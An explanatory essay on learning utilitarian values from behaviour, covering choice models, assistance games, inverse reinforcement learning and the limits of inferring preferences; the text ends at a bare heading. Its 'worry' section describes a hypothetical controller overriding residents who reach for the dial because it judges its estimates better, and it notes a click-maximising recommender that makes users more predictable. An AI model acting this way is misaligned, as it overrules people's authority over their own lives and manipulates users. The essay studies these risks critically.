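# Learning Utilitarian Values from Human Behaviour while Respecting Agency and Dignity

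## What does it mean to learn utilitarian values from what people do?

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that whether an action is right depends on the total good it does for everyone it affects. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, the standard form requires only that we make total well-being as large as possible. One practical obstacle has always been that nobody has figures for people's well-being. Some AI researchers now work on methods that could supply them. Their system would observe what people choose, estimate how much each person favours each outcome, add up the estimates and act to raise the total.

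Partial versions of this approach are already in use. Companies train chatbots on human judgments of which answer is better, and recommender systems rank items by what users are likely to click. The designers need not think of themselves as utilitarians. Critics doubt that the estimates are right. Some also doubt that accurate estimates would be enough, because people have a claim to run their own lives, and raising total utility does not by itself respect that claim.

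A simple invented example illustrates most of the difficulties. Ana, Ben and Carl share a flat with one thermostat that can be set to 18 or 21 degrees. When choosing alone, Ana picks 21 on 98 evenings in 100, while Ben and Carl each pick 18 on 82 evenings in 100. Their landlord then installs a controller that must set one temperature for the evenings when all three are at home. Its only data is the record of the choices they made alone.

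### The terms

A preference is a comparison that somebody makes. Ben prefers 18 to 21 if he ranks 18 higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective evaluations, so Ben's preference is a state of his mind rather than a setting on the dial. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to minds at all, but most economists have not gone that far. Economists do speak of revealed preference, meaning a preference inferred from what someone chose. This inference takes some care, because on the evenings when Ben picked 21 he may have had a cold, changed his mind, or knocked the dial by accident.

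Utility here means a number that a model infers or defines to represent how strongly a person favours an outcome. A model that gives Ana a utility of 5 for 21 degrees and 2 for 18 represents her as preferring 21. Earlier economists used the word for a quantity of pleasure, but the modern number fits a person's preferences and doesn't measure feeling. If only the order of the options matters, 500 and 2 would represent Ana's preference just as well.

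Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. A man who avoids the dentist for ten years shows by his choices that he prefers to stay away, but few people would say his life went better for it. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods, such as friendship, that are good for people whether or not they want them. The disagreement matters because utilitarianism began as a theory about welfare, and a system that works from choices adds up welfare only if satisfying a person's preferences is itself what makes that person's life go well. Some philosophers defend refined versions of that view, but few defend it for every preference a person has.

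Utilitarian aggregation ranks outcomes by the sum or average of everyone's utility. Suppose a parent is choosing a film for two children. The cartoon has a utility of 6 for one child and 1 for the other, while the nature film has a utility of 3 for each. The cartoon ranks higher, with a total of 7 to the nature film's 6, and it makes no difference that one child gets nearly all of the benefit.

The remaining terms are about people as choosers. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) describe agency as people wanting things, knowing things, and acting on what they know to get what they want. Agency, then, is a person's capacity to shape their own future by choosing and acting. If the landlord locks the dial at 18, Ben still gets the temperature he usually picks, but he has less agency than before.

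Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom. Freedom concerns whether someone is able to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the act are authentically theirs. If an energy company frightens a customer with false warnings about debt until she cannot bear to turn the heating up, she still controls the dial, but the company has created her motive for keeping it low.

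Dignity here means the standing of a person that forbids treating them merely as a means or as a quantity to be traded. It is the hardest of these words to define, and people have also used it to mean rank, poise and integrity. If Ana and Ben would find it funny enough to shut Carl out in the cold for an evening, the sum of utilities could favour doing it, but Carl's dignity rules it out whatever the sum. This usage owes much to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that people must never treat persons merely as means. Kant's argument for the rule is less clear than textbooks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* reports the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen's view that Kant did not base the duty of respect on an inner worth of persons, and did not use "dignity" as the name for such a worth.

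### Three steps inside one phrase

To "impute utilitarian values" to people sounds like one job. It is three, and only the first is empirical.

The first step is to infer each person's utilities. Ana's record is evidence that she prefers 21, though further evenings could count against it. The inference requires a choice model, which is an assumed link between a person's utilities and the probability of each choice, but what Ana prefers is still a question of fact. Her dial settings show only a small part of her preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, so a machine has to predict most of someone's values from a limited sample. He thinks this is feasible because human values are rationally connected and some of them are evidence for others.

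Next, the separate sets of utilities need a common scale. Each choice in the thermostat record compares two temperatures for the same person, so none compares three degrees of warmth for Ana with three degrees of coolness for Ben. Utilitarian philosophers sometimes write as if there were a shared unit, the "utile", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as fictional. There may well be a fact about which of the three people suffers most in the wrong temperature, and other evidence, such as complaints, sleep or shivering, might bear on it, but the record of solo choices does not contain it. Anyone who sets the exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's from that record alone is making a value judgment, even if it is built into the software as a default setting.

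The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that if we drop the common scale and use only each person's ranking of the options, no method of combining the rankings satisfies a short list of conditions that look reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from this that good collective decisions need richer information than rankings.

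The last step is to combine the utilities by means of a social welfare function, a rule that turns the utilities of all the people affected into one score for an outcome. Rosenfeld and Xu use a weighted average. For three residents and a temperature *t* it amounts, apart from a division by three, to

$$W(t) = w_A\,u_A(t) + w_B\,u_B(t) + w_C\,u_C(t)$$

where each *u* is a resident's utility and each *w* is a weight that the planner chooses. A landlord who learned that Carl was recovering from pneumonia might double Carl's weight. Setting all three weights to 1 gives the utilitarian sum, and Rosenfeld and Xu insist that this too is a statement about how people should count. They make the same point about ordinary machine learning. An engineer who trains a classifier for the highest average accuracy has in effect adopted a social welfare function in which every person counts equally and each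 person's utility is a correct prediction, usually without noticing. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi derives a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk, but it does not say what the weights should be.

The formula also shows why people treat the second and third steps as one. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten has the same effect on the score as multiplying her weight by ten, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale. A designer who sets every weight to 1 may believe this settles the moral question, when most of it still depends on how the units are chosen.

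Published accounts of the process tend to leave out the common scale. *What are human values* (2024) divides alignment with human values into eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target for training, and training a model on the target. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) divide the process into identifying which values are relevant, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the results. They leave out the scale because they mostly work with rankings, which have no units. Their term "utilitarian" can mislead, though, because they use it for the consensus closest to the majority. They call the consensus "egalitarian" if it keeps the distance to the most displaced individual as small as possible. Two of the three residents usually choose 18, so closeness to the majority would favour 18 however much Ana stood to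 lose. A sum of utilities has to include the size of her loss, which cannot be determined without a common scale.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates the claim that a machine serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences from the claim that a machine serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. It rejects both, but someone could accept the first and reject the second. Many disputes about this programme are easier to follow once one knows which claim a critic is attacking.

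### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the clearest statement of the programme. He objects to the way engineers normally build AI, which is to write down an objective for the machine to pursue, because outside games and puzzles people can seldom write down what they want completely and correctly. His example is the software that selects content for social media. If its objective is to maximise clicks, it can do better by making users more predictable than by finding what suits them.

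In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed three principles to replace a fixed objective, and he restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as it can. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Whatever it learns about them must ultimately come from human behaviour. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell uses "behaviour" very broadly, to include inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. By that standard, the thermostat record is only a small part of the evidence, which would also include Ben's grumbling at breakfast.

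Uncertainty about what Ben prefers affects what a controller should do only if the controller can learn more. Otherwise, it may as well act on its average guess. When Ben can give it evidence, by speaking or by reaching for the dial, waiting for that evidence can be better than acting on the guess. Russell and his colleagues formalise this as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a robot share one payoff, the human's, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it as they interact.

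Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that would explain a sequence of observed actions. An assistance game differs because the human may act differently on account of the robot. Ben might turn the dial to 18 on an evening when he hardly cares, just to teach the controller his preference. An observer who took that as an ordinary choice would misread it. Russell also argues that a machine uncertain about human preferences will generally defer to people, even letting them switch it off.

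All of this belongs to the first step, and Russell does not claim to have solved the others. His open problems include how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person, how to compare preferences between people, and how to treat the preferences of evil individuals and the desire to have more than one's neighbours. Russell's first principle is worded as though "human preferences" were a single thing to realise, but three people who share a thermostat may each want a different temperature. The utilitarian part of the programme is therefore an addition to Russell's principles. It is a natural addition, because a machine that must maximise something for several people at once has to add up their preferences or combine them in some other way.

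*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It reports that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly. These figures probably overstate how common these practices are across the field, because the reviewers drew their sample from work that cites four well-known papers on training AI systems. Three of those four train on human preferences or feedback, and such training has utility maximisation built in, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Moreover, maximising a utility function is not enough for utilitarianism, which requires summing utility across people. The review also found that 91% of the papers do not identify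 whose values the system should follow. If that is even roughly right, most of this research does not address whose utilities to include in the sum or how to weight them.

### The worry

Suppose the controller has accurate estimates of what is best for Ana, Ben and Carl, on a scale that all three accept. It then has a reason to set the temperature itself and override anyone who reaches for the dial, because changing the setting would lower their total utility. While the estimates are poor, letting people choose yields information. As the estimates improve, that reason for letting them choose weakens. The remaining reason is any satisfaction the residents take in choosing, which counts as one more utility in the sum and may be outweighed. Yet Ana may object to being overruled even if she doesn't think she knows better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*,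 a person who claims authority over some sphere of her own life is claiming that any power over it is illegitimate unless she authorises it. A better estimate of her welfare does not give the controller that authorisation. Russell sees a version of this danger for whole societies, in which people grow "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over the running of things. He thinks this might happen even if the machines were willing to stand back, because exertion is tiring and people may well design machines that are a little more helpful than they should be.

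## How does a model turn choices into utilities?

Before the controller in the shared flat could overrule anyone, it would need a choice model to estimate the residents' preferences from its count of evenings.

### From counts to a utility gap

If Ana always picked the option with the higher utility, two evenings at 18 would be enough to refute any claim that she prefers 21. Researchers usually assume something looser, that people pick the better option more often than the worse one. To make this precise, give each option a positive weight that grows with its utility, and let the chance of choosing an option be its share of the total weight. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so adding 10 to both of Ana's utilities should leave her odds unchanged. The only smooth weights that behave this way are exponential ones, which gives

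$$P(A)=\frac{e^{b u_A}}{e^{b u_A}+e^{b u_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by its numerator gives the second. This is the logistic choice model, and *b* is the rationality parameter. If option A's utility is 1 higher than option B's, the person chooses at random when *b* is 0. They pick A 73% of the time when *b* is 1, and 95% when *b* is 3.

To get from choices back to utilities, we solve for the gap:

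$$b(u_A-u_B)=\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$$

Ana picked 21 degrees on 98 of 100 evenings. If *b* is 1, the gap between her utilities for the two temperatures is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 in favour of 21. Ben and Carl each picked 18 on 82 of 100 evenings, so each has a gap of ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52 in favour of 18. The formula gives only gaps, so utilities of 5 and 1.11 would fit Ana's choices exactly as well as 105 and 101.11. Setting *b* to 1 is also a convention, because the choices determine only the product of *b* and the gap.

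The formula can measure the size of a preference only if the person sometimes lapses. If Ana had chosen 21 on all hundred evenings, it would give her an infinite gap. Estimates are also unstable when lapses are rare. Choosing 21 on one more of those evenings would have raised Ana's gap from 3.89 to 4.60, while one more evening at 18 would have raised Ben's only from 1.52 to 1.59.

### Priors, and sequences of actions

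Bayesian inference avoids the infinite answers by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible utilities before any choices are observed. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of utilities by the probability of the observed choices given those utilities, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a fourth resident, Dina, moves in and picks 21 on her first three evenings alone. The controller compares two hypotheses, that she is like Ben (an 18% chance of picking 21 on any evening) or that she is his mirror image (82%). The probability of her picking 21 on all three evenings is 0.006 under the first hypothesis and 0.551 under the second. If the controller initially gave the hypotheses equal probability, it should now assign a 99% probability to Dina preferring 21. If earlier tenants had led it to put 90% on her being like Ben, that figure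 should be 91%. The prior still has some influence after three evenings, but it would have almost none after thirty consistent ones.

Most behaviour is a series of actions, not a single choice between two settings. A cyclist might ride to work along a canal every morning, although the main road is ten minutes quicker. Inverse reinforcement learning explains the ride with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the cyclist passes through. The function is often a weighted sum of features, in this case travel time and traffic. For each candidate set of weights, the program calculates the total reward of the canal route and its alternatives. It then applies the same exponential rule to whole routes, so that a route's probability grows with its total reward. Weights that make traffic nearly irrelevant would make the canal route improbable, so the cyclist's repeated choice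 of that route is evidence against those weights.

Early algorithms assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and searched for reward functions that would make it so. Many functions always do, including one that gives zero reward to everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers in 2007 and 2008 replaced the perfect expert with a "noisily expert" one who follows the exponential rule. One of those methods also placed an explicit prior on the rewards. The paper adds that a robot which learns from watching people's morning routines that they want coffee should help them get it, rather than come to want coffee itself.

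### Choosing in order to teach

In an assistance game, a person may act partly to teach the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show why such teaching can be worthwhile.

A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the total value to the human of everything they make. Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* sets θ at 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51. The robot starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

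If the robot did not exist, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02 dollars. Suppose the robot assumes that the human still chooses this way. When it sees two staples, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it considers all values from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, with a mean of 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot does best to act as if the mean were the true value. If θ were 0.25, a staple would be worth 75 cents, and 90 staples would be worth 67.50 dollars, compared with 50 dollars for 50 of each. The robot therefore makes 90 staples, whose real value to the human is 45.90 dollars. If the human had made one of each, the robot would have inferred that θ was exactly 0.5, because at any other value a person who ignored the robot would prefer two of a kind. It would then have made 50 of each.

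| Human makes | Value (dollars) | Robot's mean estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The human gives up two cents on the first move but gains $4.08 overall. For any θ, opening with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) dollars, two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. One of each is therefore the best opening when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's best response stays the same even when it accounts for this, because the middle of that range is still 0.5.

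Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned from a demonstrated path across a grid, using 500 randomly drawn sets of rewards. Some simulated humans went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. Others chose paths meant to teach the robot, for instance by visiting two rewarding areas instead of one, and the robot performed better after learning from them. The simulations also varied how reliable the robot assumed the human's choices were, and an intermediate value worked best. The robot learned nothing if it assumed the choices were random, and it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path if it assumed they were perfect.

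In this game the human has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share a payoff. The residents of the flat don't share one, so if Ana knew that her solo evenings would help set the shared temperature, she could pick 21 every time and inflate her gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as an extension worth studying.

### Learning about one person from many

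A few choices seldom reveal how much someone cares about many different things. One way to learn more is to use other people's choices as well. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, using data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma the car can stay on course or swerve, and either way some characters live and others die. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers.

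The dilemmas involve twenty kinds of character, which Kim and colleagues break down into abstract features such as "old", "female" and "doctor". They also add features for circumstances, such as crossing on a red light. The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of the features of those who survive. The logistic model, with *b* fixed at 1, turns the difference in utility between the two outcomes into a probability of swerving. If a respondent's weight on "doctor" were 0.7, saving one more doctor would roughly double the odds of choosing that outcome, other things being equal.

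A typical visitor answers only thirteen dilemmas, too few to estimate eighteen weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a draw from a bell-shaped distribution for their group, such as a country. The model estimates the group's average and spread at the same time as the individual weights. A person's estimated weights stay close to the group average when they have answered few dilemmas, and move away from it as they answer more. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together. If people in a culture who value infancy highly also value pregnancy highly, a respondent's choice to save a baby helps predict how they would treat a pregnant woman.

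Kim and colleagues tested the model on groups of 4 to 128 respondents, fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. The model became more accurate as the number of respondents rose. A rival model that estimated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use other people's answers. Rival models that gave everyone the same weights improved with more data but missed the differences between people. The test shows that group data help, but Kim and colleagues present the accuracies as curves and quote no percentages in their discussion.

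Kim and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on predicting answers. Using 22,451 judgments by 1,727 American respondents, they compared the model's certainty about each answer with how long the person took to give it. People were slower on dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving close to 50%. This is some evidence that people find a choice hard when the utility gap is small. It also suggests that response times could help estimate the gap, which the researchers propose as future work.

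The respondents gain nothing whether the car swerves or not, so a weight describes how someone on a website trades off the lives of imaginary strangers. Adding the weights across respondents would total their opinions about who should be saved, not anyone's welfare. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) similarly object in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that such utilities measure only what individuals prefer, and a preference may rest on prejudice. They point out that a designer who leaves race out of the dilemmas has already made an ethical choice, because including it would carry any racial bias in the responses into the car's decisions. The objection is sound if someone uses the weights to decide what a car ought to do, but it doesn't undermine the model as a description of what respondents favour.

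### Utilities for a typical person

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, went further and set individual differences aside. Their ETHICS dataset tests whether language models can predict common moral judgments, and one of its five parts concerns utilitarianism. Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, judging from the viewpoint of a typical American. For example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

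A model in this task assigns a single number, *U*, to each scenario. If the workers ranked scenario 1 above scenario 2, training reduces the quantity

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(s_1)-U(s_2))}}$$

The fraction is the logistic choice model with *b* equal to 1, so the calculation is the same as in the thermostat example, with sentences in place of temperatures. Developers also use this formula to train reward models for chatbots. ETHICS measures pleasantness, however, which is closer to a hedonist's idea of welfare than to people's preferences, since people sometimes prefer the less pleasant option.

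The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, and 67.4% of a harder set from which the researchers had filtered out easy cues. Guessing would score 50%. Later results are hard to compare with these. *JETHICS* (2025), which presents a similar dataset in Japanese, reports 93.4% on utilitarianism for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 59.7% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On the original English task, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports 70.1% for a model given no examples of the task, which is below the 81.9% that ALBERT-xxlarge reached with special training. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have followed it, so today's leading systems can probably order most such pairs correctly.

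Putting two scenarios in the right order is easier than getting the sizes of their utilities right, and adding utilities together requires the right sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues examined the utilities learned by one of their models, RoBERTa-large. It gave winning 100,000 dollars a utility of 15.2, winning 101,000 dollars 14.9, and winning 101,101 dollars 11.5. A cup that was half full scored 0.2 and a cup that was half empty −1.7. The model gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher utility than being in a severe car accident. Better models may well avoid these particular errors, but a test that scores only the order of two scenarios would not detect a model that had the order right and the sizes badly wrong.

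### Language models that infer motives

All of these methods depend on a researcher to list the options or features in advance. Language models can now propose the hypotheses themselves. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to watch someone's actions and produce several possible goals, with a probability for each. Someone who takes one plate from a cupboard might be setting a table for one or for two, and taking a second plate makes two more likely. Training rewards the model for goals that are plausible to begin with and would make the observed actions likely. This is Bayesian inference, and it doesn't need a human to label the true goals. Without the plausibility requirement, the model could propose a goal that included every object in the house, which would fit almost any action. Training also rewards the model for spreading its probability over several goals.

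Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a helper fetch things for a person in a simulated household. The helper sped up the tasks by 19.1% when it used a trained version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 2.3% when it used the untrained version. When the trained model could hold only one hypothesis at a time, the speedup fell to 10.3% because the helper committed to wrong goals too early. In another experiment, with 12 human participants, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the untrained one. Google's much larger Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, but with so few participants, its lead over the trained model could easily be chance. These results concern goals that someone completes within minutes, and a helper can learn such a goal, like setting a table for two, without learning how much the dinner matters to the person.

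*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that infers a person's longer-lasting motives. The software takes screenshots of the person's computer over several days, and a language model turns these into plain observations about what the person did. A second model groups observations that seem to conflict or repeat, and writes a statement about the motive behind each group. It does this first within each day and then across days. One observation can support several statements. For example, juggling administrative tasks might suggest overcommitment if the person also volunteers for extra work, or procrastination if they also leave urgent jobs undone.

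Nine participants gave a total of 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to statements about themselves from the new method and from an existing one that mostly reports facts and habits. The new method averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and the older one averaged −0.37. For accuracy, the new method averaged 1.30 and the older one 1.72. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but so small a study could easily miss a real loss, so Zhao and colleagues are generous in concluding that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy. A high rating also doesn't show whether a statement is a true insight or is vague enough to fit most busy people.

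In a second study, 12 other participants rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks. Half the proposals drew on the participants' inferred motives, and the rest only on facts about the task. For a student writing a report, the motive-based proposal was to work in short steps with scheduled breaks, because she tended to switch to social media when the work felt uncertain. The proposal based only on the task was an outline. On a scale from 1 to 7, the motive-based proposals scored 4.60 for meeting participants' underlying needs, and the others scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

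Unlike the logistic model, this method produces sentences rather than utilities, and it does not explicitly calculate how probable the behaviour would be if a statement were true. It can use information about far more of a person's life, but its mistakes are harder to catch. The software collected data on one participant only during her spring break, and she said that several of its statements described who she was at that moment rather than who she generally is. It described another participant's cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem, although the statement had briefly made him wonder whether he cooked too much.

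## Why can behaviour alone not settle what someone values?

The participant who cooked with his friends denied that this was a problem. More screenshots could not have shown whether he was right, because a man who cares most about research but is easily distracted may spend his evenings exactly like a man who cares about both research and his friends and divides his time well.

### Many accounts of the same behaviour

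In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. The paper proves that this behaviour alone can never determine the reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof simply picks the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

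The same behaviour therefore fits a perfectly rational person who wants to do what he does, a person who wants nothing and follows a routine, and a person who wants the opposite and always picks the worst action. Even if we find a sensible account of someone, we can reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner works against the reward function, and the new account will predict the same behaviour.

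Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which opposite aims lead to the same action. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want Bob's money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers.

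The same analysis applies to Ana's thermostat record. Her 98 evenings at 21 degrees show only that the product of *b* and her utility gap is 3.89, so the designer has to supply *b* to calculate the gap.

| Account of Ana | Gap in favour of 21 |
|---|---|
| She usually picks what she prefers (*b* = 1) | 3.89 |
| She picks what she prefers more reliably (*b* = 2) | 1.95 |
| She has no preference, and the dial starts at 21 | 0 |
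| She prefers 18 but usually picks the worse option (*b* = −1) | −3.89 |

All four accounts predict 98 evenings in 100, but they don't all lead to the same temperature. Suppose the controller adds up the three residents' gaps, leaving *b* at 1 for Ben and Carl and setting aside whether the gaps share a scale. Ben and Carl have a combined gap of 3.04 in favour of 18. Ana's gap outweighs theirs only on the first account, so the controller would choose 18 on the other three.

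More evidence can rule out some explanations. If the landlord started the dial at 18 for a month and Ana kept turning it up, we would know that she wasn't just leaving it alone. But she might still be acting from habit, or consistently choosing temperatures that make her uncomfortable. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows for any amount of such evidence, because they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to resolve. A cyclist who rides along a canal may dislike traffic or like water. If we can assume that the cyclist chooses well, a choice between a quiet inland lane and a busy waterfront would show which.

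### Why simplicity does not help

Many theories fit any body of data, and scientists choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The absurd accounts, such as "She does this whatever she wants", come close to that limit because they add only a short instruction to that program.

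A sensible account of someone's behaviour has to separate what they value from how they err, which means specifying the size of every bias that affects their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. Because sensible accounts must include such details, Armstrong and Mindermann expect them to be longer than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would select an absurd one. They offer this as a conjecture, and their evidence is indirect. For example, they note that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would still barely distinguish sensible accounts from absurd ones.

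The reversed account of a person differs from the original by little more than two minus signs. Even a few symbols might matter under a prior that halves an account's probability for every extra bit, since ten bits would make an account about a thousand times less likely. But the true account may not be the shorter one.

Still, people judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Calling them normative doesn't make Ana's preference a matter of opinion, since there may be a fact about it in her brain, just as Alice's reasoning would reveal whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner. But an observer who examined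 Ana's brain would need to know what each part represents.

### What limited attention hides

It is easy to dismiss the idea that Ana is an expert at making herself uncomfortable. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that the problem survives without any such people. Xing's model is about people who want sensible things but don't examine every choice with equal care:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = d + a\,(u_A-u_B)$$

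The multiplier *a*, which is never negative, represents attention, meaning how much of the real difference between the options affects the choice. The default *d* covers anything that favours A regardless of its value, such as being listed first or, in Ana's case, the initial setting of the dial. Both can vary between comparisons. Whatever utilities and levels of attention we propose, we can choose a *d* for each comparison that makes the formula match the data exactly. More labels of the same kind or a larger reward model therefore do not help.

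The ambiguity of behaviour matters most when people's choices split evenly. If raters divide 50–50 between two chatbot answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters notice. A standard reward model treats both cases as a small gap in utility. Collecting more labels is also an inefficient remedy for poor attention, because when signals are weak, halving attention roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which option is better.

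Other measurements can add information that the labels lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was each time. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with about as large a shift towards choosing it as a full step of real difference, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

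Companies that pay people to rate chatbot answers could also record response times, but they would still have to interpret them. In the bar experiment, the researchers knew the true differences, so they could check that people responded more slowly when the differences were small. When nobody knows the true difference, a slow response might mean that the options are close, or that they differ greatly in a way that took the rater a while to find.

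### When the assumed model of error is wrong

In practice, designers usually assume that everyone follows the logistic rule with the same reliability in every comparison. Xing gives an example where this assumption reverses a ranking. Three answers, A, B and C, have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right in each case, and the margins differ only because C's faults are easy to see beside B and hard to see beside A. A standard reward model must give each answer a single score. It puts B well above C to fit the 88%, while the 60% preference for A over C keeps A closer to C. The best fit gives B about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C 0. A system trained on these scores would favour B over A, although A is better and most raters preferred it to B.

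Attention varies tenfold between the pairs in this example, so the assumed model is more than slightly wrong. Variation on that scale is still plausible, because the participants in the bar experiment differed sixfold in how strongly they responded to the same difference.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof by other researchers that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The instability of Ana's estimated gap helps show how this can happen. Suppose a guest knocked the dial down to 18 on both of the evenings when it was at that setting. Ana herself then never lapsed, and her estimated gap is finite only because the model attributes the guest's accidents to her.

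It is less clear how much harm this does in real systems. If each chatbot had a single true score, the margins between chatbots would be consistent, so we could work out how A fares against C from how A fares against B and B against C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. The votes were more inconsistent than chance would explain (p = 0.008), but the best set of single scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote. Some of the inconsistency may come from pooling voters with different tastes, and it was no longer clearly significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Even a close fit would not prove that the scores measure utility. For instance, if voters consistently favour a familiar format, single scores can fit their choices perfectly while including a bonus for that format.

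### Learning or judging how people err

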